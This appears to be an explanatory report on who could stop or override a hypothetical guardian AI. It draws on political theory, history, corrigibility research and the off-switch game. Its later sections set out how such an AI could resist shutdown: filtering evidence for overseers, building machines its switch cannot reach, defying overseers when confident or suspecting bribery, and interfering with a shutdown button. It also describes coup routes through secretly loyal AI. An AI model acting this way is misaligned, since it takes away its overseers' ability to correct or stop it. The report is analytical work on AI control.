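# Who may suspend or override a guardian AI

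## What a guardian AI is and what it means to suspend or override it

A guardian AI is a proposed AI system, not yet built, that would enforce a short list of shared rules among communities that otherwise live by their own values. The communities could be countries, cities, or settlements built around a religion or a way of life, and each would keep its own laws, schools and economy. The shared rules, called the minimal framework, would bind everyone. Examples are bans on attacking other communities, on weapons of mass destruction and on preventing people from leaving. The guardian would watch for breaches, decide when one had happened, and enforce that decision itself, with robots, drones or control over networks. In this report, a "ruling" means both the decision and the enforcement it orders.

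A guardian AI strong enough to hold every community to the rules would sometimes be wrong, and somebody would then need the power to stop it. If nobody could stop it, a faulty system would govern everyone without appeal, but whoever holds that power can decide which rules the guardian enforces and against whom. The holder could be a court, a large majority of the communities, a council whose members each hold a key, or the states or companies that founded the guardian. The people who first imagined guardians wrote little about this choice, and their designs leave most of the correction to the machine.

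### Three earlier proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, described an early version of a guardian AI in 2001 and named it the "Sysop", after the system operator of a computer network. The Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary of Yudkowsky's ideas from that year, defines the Sysop as a superintelligence acting as the operating system for all the matter in human space. Yudkowsky wanted to solve a problem that arises when people live in separate communities. A single aggressive community can destroy the rest if attack is easier than defence, but if defence is easier, outsiders can't stop rulers from torturing members of their own community. A Sysop would prevent both by blocking the harmful act, much as a computer blocks an illegal operation. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but the Sysop would stop them from turning it into a laser aimed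 at a neighbour's house.

Yudkowsky's provisions for correcting the system apply mostly while programmers are still building it. The AI would treat its goals as hypotheses about what is right, so that a programmer's correction would count as evidence rather than an attack. The provisions also include a "controlled ascent", which the Alignment Forum summary describes as a temporary delay while the programmers catch up with a fast-improving AI. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI stops improving itself after 50,000 improvements that no programmer has reviewed, shuts itself down at 51,000, and meets a hard-wired shutdown at 51,050 if it has ignored both limits. Yudkowsky thought that, past a certain level of intelligence, such safeguards work only if the AI agrees with the reasons for them. The design provides no outside body to appeal to once the Sysop is finished, though in 2004 Yudkowsky proposed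 a "Last Judge", a person with one veto before launch. Yudkowsky relied on the claim that the urge to abuse power is a product of human evolution, which a well-designed AI need not share, and the design has no other safeguard if that claim is false for a particular system.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something weaker and, at least at first, temporary. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argued that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage with less money and skill, while government regulators are too slow to keep up. He suggested building an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and controlling a large force of robots. It would delay the "Singularity", the point at which AI improves itself far beyond human understanding, while people worked out how to reach that point safely.

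Several of the goals that Goertzel would program into the AI Nanny bear on stopping or correcting it:

- It must cede control of the world within 200 years, a figure that Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.
- It has a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance.
- It must stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misreading its goals.
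- It has a strong inhibition against changing those goals.

No human can use any of these apparent checks to make the Nanny stop. For the second goal, the Nanny estimates what a majority of people would think instead of holding a vote. After 200 years, it hands over control to a more intelligent AI, not to a human government. Goertzel's 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a Nanny that blocks the Singularity permanently and so has no handover deadline.

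Goertzel addressed the objection that people who found a mistake in the Nanny's goals would be unable to correct it, because the Nanny would protect those goals. He called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", pointed to the goal of staying open to suggestions, and conceded that the Nanny might misread that goal too. He thought the risk was worth taking because the alternatives were worse. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers who studied the risks of advanced AI, argued that a safe Nanny would require solutions to most or all of the problems that stand in the way of a fully benevolent AI. Their argument applies to the Nanny's openness to correction, the part of Goertzel's scheme most relevant here, because building a Nanny that reliably listens when people tell it that it is wrong is already a large part of the harder project.

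The third source treats enforcement by AI mainly as a way to make institutions last. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could keep a set of values in force indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) recounts their method. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by designing all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places so that no one can easily destroy them all. It also reloads the original from time to time to check that the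 working copies have not drifted.

The corrections in this scheme are all meant to keep the AGI faithful to the original text. A lawful government that decided the text was a mistake would face the same scattered copies as a saboteur. The founders could write a procedure for suspension or amendment into the constitution, which the AGI would enforce along with everything else, but they would have to think of it at the start. Forethought also describes a version closer to a guardian among equals, in which two countries bind themselves, indefinitely or for a limited time, by a treaty that AGI enforces. Each country would need to verify that every military and police AI on both sides follows the treaty, which depends on future advances in reading a system's goals from its weights.

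### Rost's specification

A human power to stop the system becomes part of the definition in recent work by Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets out five conditions that an arrangement must meet to count as "bounded superintelligent authority":

1. An AI system whose abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution, across many areas relevant to governing, has a defined role in a structure with several levels of government.
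2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified domain, such as checking compliance with a treaty or monitoring threats to human survival.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly delegated.
4. Override mechanisms in the constitution allow human institutions to "constrain, suspend, replace, or dissolve" the system's role.
5. The arrangement lapses unless its human principals periodically reauthorise it.

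Rost's definition excludes world government, unlimited authority and any replacement of democratic self-rule. It also assumes that the system is at least trying to carry out its mandate, because Rost thinks the question of governance would be moot if the system had purposes of its own. Rost does not recommend building such a system, but uses the definition to test theories of government against an extreme case. The theories do badly, largely because people could not judge the work of a system so much more capable than themselves.

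A guardian AI fits this description closely, except that it need not be superintelligent. A system with roughly human judgement, many sensors and a fleet of drones could enforce a ban on pandemic weapons, and it would raise most of the same questions about who may stop it. Rost requires that "identifiable human institutions" hold the authority to override and have the abilities needed to use it, but does not specify which institutions these should be.

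### The laboratory case

In an invented example, twelve communities share a minimal framework that includes a ban on pandemic weapons, and a guardian AI enforces it. The guardian concludes that a laboratory in one of the communities is growing an influenza virus altered to spread more easily between people, and it orders the laboratory closed. Its machines will lock the building within a day and burn the virus stocks ten days later. The community replies that the laboratory makes vaccines, that vaccine makers have to work with live virus, and that people will die next winter without the doses.

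The other eleven cannot settle the matter by looking at the equipment, since much of what is used to grow a virus serves either purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention faces the same difficulty. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a breach often depends on what the agents are for. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system", as Fluegel (2025) reports. The United States had until then opposed verification machinery for the treaty for more than two decades, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. An AI verifier would do much less than a guardian. It would report a suspected breach and leave governments to argue about the response, whereas the guardian in the laboratory case has already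 sent its machines.

### Five powers in one word

"Overriding" the guardian could refer to any of five powers. Rost's four verbs all apply to the system's role as a whole, so none of them quite fits a community that only wants the guardian to leave its laboratory alone for two weeks while experts look inside.

*Suspending one ruling* would meet that request. The machines halt at the laboratory door, and the guardian carries on everywhere else. This is the mildest of the five powers, but the delay can do harm. If the laboratory is making a weapon, two weeks may be long enough to finish it or to move the stocks to another cellar. If the override holder keeps renewing the suspension, it also becomes a permanent reversal without anyone having to argue that the ruling was wrong.

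*Suspending all enforcement* switches the guardian off in all twelve communities. This is warranted in some cases, such as when hackers have fed the guardian false data, or when the error about the laboratory comes from a fault that will produce similar errors elsewhere. But it removes protection from eleven communities that had no part in the quarrel, and anyone planning an attack will know when to begin. A body that holds only this power can also use it to protect a guilty friend, by threatening to leave everybody undefended.

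*Reversing a ruling* reopens the laboratory for good. Whoever does this must judge the facts and decide what the ban means, and after enough reversals the override holder's reading of the ban is the one that counts. If the holder reverses rulings against its allies and lets the others stand, the ban binds only the holder's opponents, even though its wording is unchanged. By the eleventh day the virus stocks have been burned, and no reversal can restore them. A proposal by the independent researcher Lucas Assis for a constitution shared by humans and AIs would block any act of government that cannot be validly undone. In the laboratory case that rule would let the guardian lock the building but not burn the stocks, which seems sensible. However, the rule covers only what the government does. A virus escape is also irreversible, and if the locks were likely to fail, the rule would protect the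 stocks while endangering the people living nearby.

*Changing the rules* affects every later case, which is more power than anyone needs to correct a mistake about one laboratory. The communities might exempt vaccine laboratories from the ban, which would settle this dispute but let any future weapons programme claim to be a vaccine laboratory. They might instead add rules, such as a ban on one community's religion. The guardian would enforce that just as it enforces the ban on plagues, so a majority could turn a minimal framework into a full code of law, or drop the rule that lets people leave.

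*Replacing the system* is the remedy when the guardian is beyond repair, and it is also the most useful form of override to anyone who wants to rule. The people who train and install the successor shape every ruling it will make, and outsiders may find their influence hard to detect, whereas a skewed reversal leaves a public decision that others can criticise. Replacement also creates a gap, because somebody has to keep the peace after the old guardian stops and before the new one can be trusted. Dissolving the role altogether, which Rost's definition also permits, makes that gap permanent.

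If a constitution grants "the power to override" without specifying which of these powers it means, whoever holds it can decide what it covers. It might be sensible to let a panel of three scientists halt one closure for two weeks, but alarming to let them choose the next guardian. An assembly of all twelve communities might be good at amending the ban but far too slow to stop the machines before they reach a laboratory.

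### Two ways to go wrong

If the laboratory is making a weapon, but the override holder believes the story about vaccines and halts the closure, that is a wrongful override, which stops enforcement that should have gone ahead. If the laboratory is making vaccines and the override holder hesitates, cannot agree, or never hears of the case, the machines burn the stocks and the doses do not arrive. That is a missed override, a failure to stop enforcement that should have been stopped. The two cases look the same to the holder at the time of the decision, because what the laboratory is making is the fact in dispute. Making the guardian easier to stop will tend to produce more wrongful overrides and fewer missed ones, unless the override holder also gets better evidence.

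A wrongful override in this case exposes all twelve communities to a plague, whereas a missed override at first harms only one. The other eleven may tolerate that harm, at least until the same fault leads the guardian to act against one of their laboratories. A missed override is also less likely to be discovered. An outbreak would expose a wrongful override within weeks, but after a missed override the best evidence has burned, the guardian's records describe a weapons programme that it closed in time, and the only people who dispute that account are the ones it found guilty.

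## How the power to stop can become the power to rule

Whichever way an override holder errs, the communities will want someone who can correct the error. They could place a second body above the holder, but that body could also err, or use its position to give the holder orders.

### Hobbes's regress

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, writing just after the civil war of the 1640s, concluded that no such arrangement could work. In *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) attacked the opinion that the sovereign, the person or assembly with final authority in a state, is subject to the state's laws. He argued that if the laws bind the sovereign, somebody must be able to judge whether the sovereign has broken them and punish the sovereign for it, and whoever can do that is the real sovereign. But the new sovereign needs a judge for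 the same reason, and that judge needs another, "and so continually without end". In an earlier chapter, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he concluded that anyone who wants to reduce a sovereign's power must submit to a greater one.

By this argument, a panel that can override a guardian AI rules, unless an assembly can dismiss the panel, in which case the assembly rules. The communities can add as many layers as they like, but the top one will still have nobody above it.

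Hobbes also rejected splitting power between equals. He described a "mixed monarchy" in which an assembly controls taxes, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He called this three factions rather than a government, and compared it to a man with other men growing out of his sides. Even one small limit worried him, and he gave the example of the Athenians, who had made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis, so that Solon had to feign madness to raise the subject. The story also counts against Hobbes, because the Athenians' trouble came from having no lawful way to reconsider a mistake.

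England soon adopted something close to the arrangement that Hobbes thought impossible. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist on who controls AI companies, recounts a well-known explanation by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before 1688 the crown often broke the terms of its loans, so lenders charged it higher interest. Afterwards, major changes to taxes or loans needed Parliament's consent. The bargain held because Parliament could fund the crown or threaten to remove it, and both sides did better by complying. Bodies can check one another, each with the final say on some matters and none on all, whereas Hobbes assumed that each body must answer to one above it.

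A circle of this kind needs members with some strength of their own, such as money, soldiers or voters. A guardian AI would hold most of the force in its world, and the bodies around it might have no strength beyond the control over it that its constitution gives them. If one of them gained full control of the AI, the others would have little means to resist. Hobbes's argument is a fair warning about a system with a single enforcer, though it fails as a general proof.

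### Schmitt and the power to suspend everything

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later supported the Nazi regime, defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the "state of exception", an emergency in which the law is set aside. According to the reconstruction of his *Political Theology* (1922) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he argued that legal rules work only in roughly normal conditions, and that nobody can list in advance every emergency or the measures it will require. Somebody must therefore be able to decide that conditions are abnormal and set the law aside. For Schmitt, the sovereign must in fact be able to suspend the law entirely and then restore order by force, whether or not the constitution grants that authority.

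Many modern democracies plainly have legal systems but seem to have nobody who could do this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. One reason is that thousands of police officers, judges and clerks carry out the law in those countries, and no single order would stop them all. With a guardian AI, a person entitled to suspend all enforcement could do so with one instruction, which no president of an established democracy can do. Schmitt's definition therefore fits a world with a guardian AI better than it fits most modern states.

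The comparison with Schmitt's sovereign fits only in part, because that sovereign also needs force once the law has stopped. If the holder of the switch has no army, turning off the guardian lets the strongest community decide. The switch makes its holder sovereign only if the holder, or a reliable ally, can act while the machines are idle.

In July 1932 the German national government used its emergency powers under Article 48 of the constitution to remove the government of Prussia, the largest state in the federation. According to Vinx, in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, it claimed that this was necessary to restore public order. It also accused Prussia of violating its obligations to the nation, without specifying the charge in the decree. Schmitt helped to defend the takeover in court. The override holder could do the same to the laboratory's community if it could declare an emergency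 and decide for itself what counted as one.

### Kelsen's court

Schmitt wanted the German president to protect the constitution. His main opponent, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, wanted a court to do it. Kelsen had helped found Austria's Constitutional Court and served on it as a judge. *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution* (Górnisiewicz, 2021) traces their exchange. Kelsen's court would be a "negative legislator", able to strike down laws but not to write them. He argued that nobody should judge their own case, so neither parliament nor the president should decide whether their own acts were lawful. The court would have the last word on this narrow question and depend on others for everything else.

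Kelsen accepted that politics would influence judges. He proposed that parliament elect some of them in rough proportion to the strength of the parties, so that this influence would at least be open. He also warned that vague words in a constitution, such as "justice", could give a court the powers of a parliament.

Schmitt replied that the vagueness was unavoidable because constitutions are compromises between people who disagree, and that a court makes law when it chooses between conflicting clauses. He also complained that courts act too late in a crisis. Bassok adds in *The Schmitelsen Court* (2020) that the two men disagreed about why anyone should obey. Kelsen's judges get their authority from legal expertise, whereas Schmitt thought that the protector of a constitution needs popular support, because expertise cannot settle what kind of community the people want to be. Kelsen answered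 that a president is no more neutral than a judge, since a party usually puts the president in office.

The laboratory case partly supports both Schmitt and Kelsen. If the framework bans "pandemic weapons" without defining them, a court that reopens the laboratory is deciding how much live virus a vaccine maker may keep. The court is then acting as a legislator, as Schmitt said it would. But people drafting a short list of rules can use Kelsen's remedy of tighter wording. They could limit quantities and name the experiments that require inspection.

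A single machine enforcer changes Kelsen's scheme in another way. A human constitutional court has no police of its own, and officials can delay or refuse to carry out its orders. That limits a court that has gone too far, but it also lets a government ignore a court that is right. In October 1932 the German court found part of the Prussian takeover unlawful, but the national government's appointees kept control of Prussia anyway. A guardian that obeyed the court would carry out its order everywhere at once, which would give the judges more power than Kelsen intended, but if it refused, they would have no one else to enforce the order.

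### Hart's limits without a superior

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the first step of the regress in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He was answering John Austin, a nineteenth-century jurist who defined law as the commands of a sovereign whom no law can limit. Hart observed that a limit on a lawmaker can be a condition that an act must meet to count as law, rather than an order from somebody higher. If a constitution requires the votes of two chambers, a bill passed by only one is not a law, and nobody has to punish that chamber for disobedience. What counts as law ultimately depends on a practice that judges and other officials share without needing a sovereign to order them to share it.

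Engineers could build this idea directly into a guardian. A suspension order that ran too long or came from the wrong people would have no effect on the machines, so no higher body would need to punish the override holder for sending it.

But somebody still has to check whether an order meets the conditions. Suppose the holder may suspend a ruling "where the evidence is doubtful". If the guardian applies this test, it can reject any suspension by finding its own evidence clear, so it decides the limits of the power meant to restrain it. Conditions that a simple separate device can verify, such as a date or a number of signatures, largely avoid this problem by leaving out the question of whether the suspension is justified.

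Hart's theory also relies on a large number of officials. A faction that wanted to change the test for what counts as law would need thousands of them to go along with it. Under a guardian, a few engineers with access to the software might change the test in an afternoon. Hart shows that power can have legal limits without a higher power above it, but people still have to maintain those limits, and a guardian does the work that used to require those people.

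### Fewer people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take up this loss in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator has needed soldiers who will fire and officials who will administer, and coups have failed because such people refused. If AI systems can do their jobs, a small group no longer needs their consent. The report describes three ways in which this could happen:

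- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Somebody builds a secret loyalty into an AI system that appears to serve the public.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI capable of planning or carrying out a coup, for example by devising strategies or cyberattacks.

All three routes apply to a guardian. If the constitution gives one person the power to redirect its machines, that person has the loyal army described in the first route without needing a conspiracy. If the guardian were secretly loyal to someone else, that person would hold a second override not listed in the constitution, and the official holder might discover it only when a suspension order failed. Exclusive access to the guardian's software would matter most while a small team was replacing it.

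Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers set and enforce rules against using AI for coups, audit systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, strengthen oversight of AI projects, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Using several suppliers fits badly with having a single guardian, since a hidden loyalty in that system would affect every community. Audits fit better, but whoever chooses the auditors would help decide whether the guardian can be trusted.

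### How a power to stop can be sold

A holder that can only stop a guardian AI's enforcement has no direct power to give orders, but it can still make people obey if they depend on that enforcement for protection. It can threaten to suspend the enforcement unless they meet its demands, which might be for money, a vote, a trade concession or the closure of a hostile newspaper.

How well this works depends on what the holder can suspend. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a suspension lasts a month and that the guardian's protection is worth 10 units a month to each of the twelve communities. One community's government holds the override. Keeping the laboratory open for the month is worth 6 units to the community that owns it, and the risk of a plague is a loss of 1 unit to each of the other eleven, including the holder's.

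Suppose first that the holder, acting alone, can suspend the closure. It will do so for any payment above 1, and the laboratory's community will pay anything below 6. If they settle on 3.5, each comes out 2.5 ahead, while the ten communities outside the deal lose 10 between them. The holder can also ask those ten to pay it to let the closure proceed. Selling the suspension would earn it at most 5 after subtracting its own risk, so it will accept slightly more than 5 from the ten together. They will probably pay, since each would give about half a unit to avoid a risk valued at 1, although the framework already entitled them to that protection for free.

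A holder that can only suspend all enforcement at once cannot sell a suspension to the laboratory's community, which would gain 6 from it but lose 10. The holder can instead threaten to switch off the guardian unless each of the other eleven communities pays it 2 a month, or 22 in all. Paying 2 would leave each community better off than losing 10. But the holder would also lose 10 a month if it carried out the threat, so the others have good reason to refuse and wait. If the holder has its own army and would lose only 1 a month without the guardian, it can outlast the others, who will be under pressure to pay.

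The power over single rulings therefore invites small, frequent corruption, while the power over all enforcement lets a holder that can do without the guardian extort far more. The example ignores possible retaliation by the other communities, which might dismiss the holder or cut off its trade. It also treats the holder as a whole community. An official who takes a bribe keeps all of it but bears only a tiny share of the community's loss, so even the power to suspend all enforcement may be open to bribery if one person can use it.

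### The Roman tribunes

Rome's common citizens, the plebeians, elected ten tribunes each year to protect them from the aristocratic magistrates. A tribune could block an act of a magistrate, a decree of the senate or a proposal by another tribune, and Romans could lawfully kill anyone who harmed a tribune. According to the Roman historian Livy, two tribunes, Licinius and Sextius, used this power in the 370s BC to stop the election of Rome's senior magistrates for five years. They lifted the block when war broke out with the town of Velitrae, but stayed in office because the plebeians kept re-electing them. In 367 BC, after several more years of conflict, the state accepted their laws on debt and land and opened the consulship, Rome's highest regular office, to plebeians. Modern historians doubt that the blockade lasted so long. If Livy was broadly right, the veto gave the tribunes a way to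 press for legislation in a cause that most readers today would support, though it did not win the laws by itself.

A tribune served for a year, faced nine colleagues with the same veto, and had no power beyond about a mile from the city. These limits did not always prevent deadlock. In 133 BC the tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed a land reform proposed by his colleague Tiberius Gracchus. Gracchus responded by blocking public business and persuading the assembly to remove Octavius from office. A mob led by senators killed Gracchus later that year. Hobbes thought such conflicts, and the civil wars that followed, arose because neither the senate nor the people claimed the whole power of the state.

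Augustus, Rome's first emperor, ended the deadlock by taking the tribunes' powers without their limits. In 23 BC he received those powers for life without holding the office, so he faced no annual election. He could veto any act, summon the senate and propose laws, all in the name of protecting ordinary citizens. Tacitus, writing about a century later, thought Augustus chose the title "tribunician power" to stand above everyone else without calling himself king or dictator. Augustus already commanded most of the legions, so the veto alone did not make him ruler, but it made his rule look lawful. He later shared the tribunes' powers with the men he wanted as partners or successors.

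### The Polish liberum veto

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, the *liberum veto* ("free veto") let a single member of parliament end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had already passed. Its defenders saw it as a protection against royal tyranny and against majorities. In 1652, Władysław Siciński became the first deputy to end a session alone when he refused to let it run past its time limit. Historians usually describe him as a follower of Janusz Radziwiłł, one of the country's great landowners.

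About 150 parliaments met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributed 32 of those failures to the liberum veto. Such failures became more common over time, and during the reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one parliament passed any laws.

Foreign governments and wealthy families bought some of these objections. At the parliament of 1744, a deputy named Józef Wilczewski announced that Prussian agents had given him money to help wreck the session. Russia and Prussia also agreed by treaty in 1764 to preserve Poland's constitution, including the veto, and Russia made itself the guarantor of that constitution in 1768. After the Poles abolished the veto in 1791, Russia invaded, and in 1793 Russia and Prussia each annexed a large part of the country.

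The liberum veto resembled the power to suspend all enforcement, which was hard to sell in the bargaining example. The veto sold well in Poland because its buyers did not suffer from the paralysis it caused. Prussia and Russia gained from a weak neighbour, and the great landowners had private armies. The buyers gained the power, not the deputies, and by the 1760s the Russian ambassador was among the most powerful men in the country. Poland's collapse had other causes, including a poor crown and bitter rivalry among the landowning families, but the veto gave outsiders a cheap way to block the reforms that might have helped.

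### Domination by someone who never interferes

An override holder can have power over the communities without ever suspending a ruling. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of power domination. As Rost summarises his account, people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. Interference is arbitrary in this sense when the people affected have no effective control over it. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still has to keep the master in a good mood.

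An unchecked guardian fails this test even if all its rulings are correct, because each community depends on it to remain fair. An unchecked override holder fails for the same reason, so giving one holder an unlimited override moves the domination from the machine to the holder. The twelve communities know that the holder could leave any of them undefended, so they will avoid offending it, and it will dominate them without ever suspending the guardian.

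Pettit's remedy is to give citizens an equal share in controlling those who hold power over them. Rost argues that the usual republican reforms have no clear target when domination comes from a system's superior intelligence. A guardian with roughly human judgement is an easier case because its power comes mainly from its control of force, which its designers can limit or divide.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected more broadly in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that any group of people strong enough to restrain a government is also strong enough to dominate a minority, so the capacity that Pettit condemns never disappears. This is close to Hobbes's regress, with the people as the last judge. It suggests that no choice of override holder can remove domination altogether, but the choice still affects how many people must agree before anyone can dominate others.

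### Five questions for an override holder

These arguments and histories suggest five questions for judging whether an override holder has become the sovereign:

1. Can it command as well as stop?
2. Can it act alone?
3. Can it act without any limit of time?
4. Does it choose its own members or successors?
5. Does it judge complaints about its own conduct?

The Roman and Polish cases give different answers.

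| Holder | Commands | Acts alone | No time limit | Chooses members | Judges own case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman tribune | Partly, by proposing laws | Yes, unless a colleague objects | No, one year | No | Largely, while in office |
| Augustus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polish deputy | No | Yes | No, but cancelled laws stay cancelled | No | Yes, no reasons needed |

An AI company can have nearly the same position over its own system as the one in Augustus's row. *The Enlightened Absolutists* criticizes Anthropic for this, because the company writes, interprets and enforces the constitution for its AI model Claude and can rewrite it at will. The essay proposes an outside board of five to seven people who could delay a model's release by 90 days while independent reviewers examine it. On its own authority, the board could not issue orders or delay a release indefinitely.

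The power to command deserves the most weight, because a holder that can direct the guardian's machines is a ruler for as long as it holds office. But a holder that can only stop the guardian can also be dangerous, as the Polish deputies showed, if it can act alone and doesn't have to justify its decisions to anyone. Small details can also affect whether a holder becomes a ruler. Three scientists who may halt the laboratory's closure for two weeks are not sovereign if someone else appoints them and hears complaints against them. But if they may renew the halt as often as they like, the laboratory's community will have a reason to please them every two weeks.

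## What makes an AI enforcer impossible to stop

Careful limits on an override holder are of no use if the guardian AI carries on after the holder orders it to stop. Suppose the three scientists decide, before the machines reach the laboratory, to halt the closure for two weeks. Their order could fail for any of four reasons:

- The guardian resists, by ignoring the order or by making sure that nobody sends it.
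- Nobody has the technical means, because no switch reaches the machines.
- Nobody has the legal authority, because the constitution does not cover this kind of ruling or names a body that no longer exists.
- Stopping costs too much, because the communities depend on the guardian for their safety and dare not interrupt it.

Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Scientists cannot stop an obedient guardian if their order cannot reach it, and communities may have a working switch but be too afraid to use it.

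### Corrigibility

AI researchers have worked mostly on resistance. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the name "corrigible" to an AI that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it despite that incentive. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four properties they wanted:

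1. The AI tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

A guardian could lack some of these properties without ever refusing an order. It supplies most of the evidence about the laboratory, so it could prevent a suspension by showing the scientists only the incriminating samples. If it builds new drones that don't respond to the scientists' switch, the switch becomes useless even though nobody has tampered with it.

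Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an AI shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. At best, an AI could be indifferent between disabling the button and shutting down, and any small advantage to one option would make the AI prefer it.

### The off-switch game

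*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions in which an AI would benefit from keeping its off switch. The robot in the game aims to do what a human would prefer, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Turning off is worth zero. The human knows the value of acting, which may be positive or negative, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

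If a human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, a robot that waits for the human's decision keeps every possible gain and replaces every possible loss with zero. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, because the robot learns which from the human's decision.

Suppose a guardian AI is deciding whether to close a laboratory. It estimates a probability of 0.8 that the laboratory is making a weapon, in which case closing it is worth +10, and a probability of 0.2 that it is making vaccines, in which case closing it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to a perfect overseer has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the overseer stops the closure if it is a mistake.

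Now suppose the overseer errs with probability *e*, whichever case is true. A justified closure goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 8(1 − *e*). A mistaken one goes ahead with probability *e*, which costs 4*e*. Deferring is therefore worth

8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*

Deferring is worth more than 4 only if *e*, the overseer's error rate, is below one third. It is worth 6.8 if the overseer is wrong 10% of the time but 3.2 if the overseer is wrong 40% of the time, in which case a guardian that follows this calculation will lock the laboratory without waiting.

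Only wrongful overrides can make deferring to an overseer worse than acting alone. An overseer who approves everything misses every mistake, but deferring to that overseer is still worth 4, the same as acting alone. A guardian built on this principle would therefore accept a panel that never objects, but it might defy one that objects too often.

The guardian also has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If it raises the probability of a weapon from 0.8 to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so deferring is better only if the overseer errs in less than about 2% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of an action's value defers only to a human who never errs. This is sometimes desirable. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.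 But a guardian can also be certain because someone has corrupted its data. It would then refuse to let even competent scientists switch it off, just when communities most need them to.

### When the guardian doubts its overseers

Now suppose the guardian thinks the laboratory's community may have bribed the panel to stop the closure whatever the facts. Deferring is worth 0 if the panel is bribed and 6.8 if it is honest but errs a tenth of the time. The guardian does better by acting alone once it puts the chance of bribery above about 41%. If it instead fears a hostile panel, which would stop only justified closures and allow only mistaken ones, deferring could be worth −4, and the threshold falls to about 26%.

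Anyone who wants the closure to go ahead can exploit this without approaching the panel. Planting evidence that someone else bribed the scientists might be enough to make the guardian disregard them.

Overseers may also disagree, a case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work. If two equally reliable overseers want the same outcome and make independent mistakes, a "stop" from one and a "proceed" from the other cancel out, leaving the guardian with its original odds. Acting is then worth 4, compared with 0 for stopping. The constitution may provide that one objection is enough to stop the guardian, but a guardian that obeys only when obedience has the higher expected value would have a reason to ignore that provision.

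The overseers may also agree on the facts but want different things. In the game, a single human's preferences define what an action is worth. But closing a laboratory could benefit eleven communities and badly hurt a twelfth, so somebody has to decide how much each community's loss counts before the guardian can calculate what the closure is worth. If the guardian just adds up gains and losses, a large enough group of neighbours can outweigh one community every time, which a minimal framework should prevent.

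### Thornley's theorems

Communities might prefer a guardian that obeys stop orders as a fixed rule, even when it expects the result to be worse. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about why such an AI is hard to build. The first, which Thorstad sets out in detail, concerns an AI with a shutdown button. If the AI leaves the button alone, somebody will press it with probability *g*. The AI can lower that probability to *f* by interfering, or raise it by pressing the button itself. If it prefers what it expects while running to what it expects after shutdown, it will interfere, because that raises its chance of the better result from 1 − *g* to 1 − *f*. If it prefers what it expects after shutdown, it will try to get itself shut down.

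The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- The AI's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- Moving probability between results that it values equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

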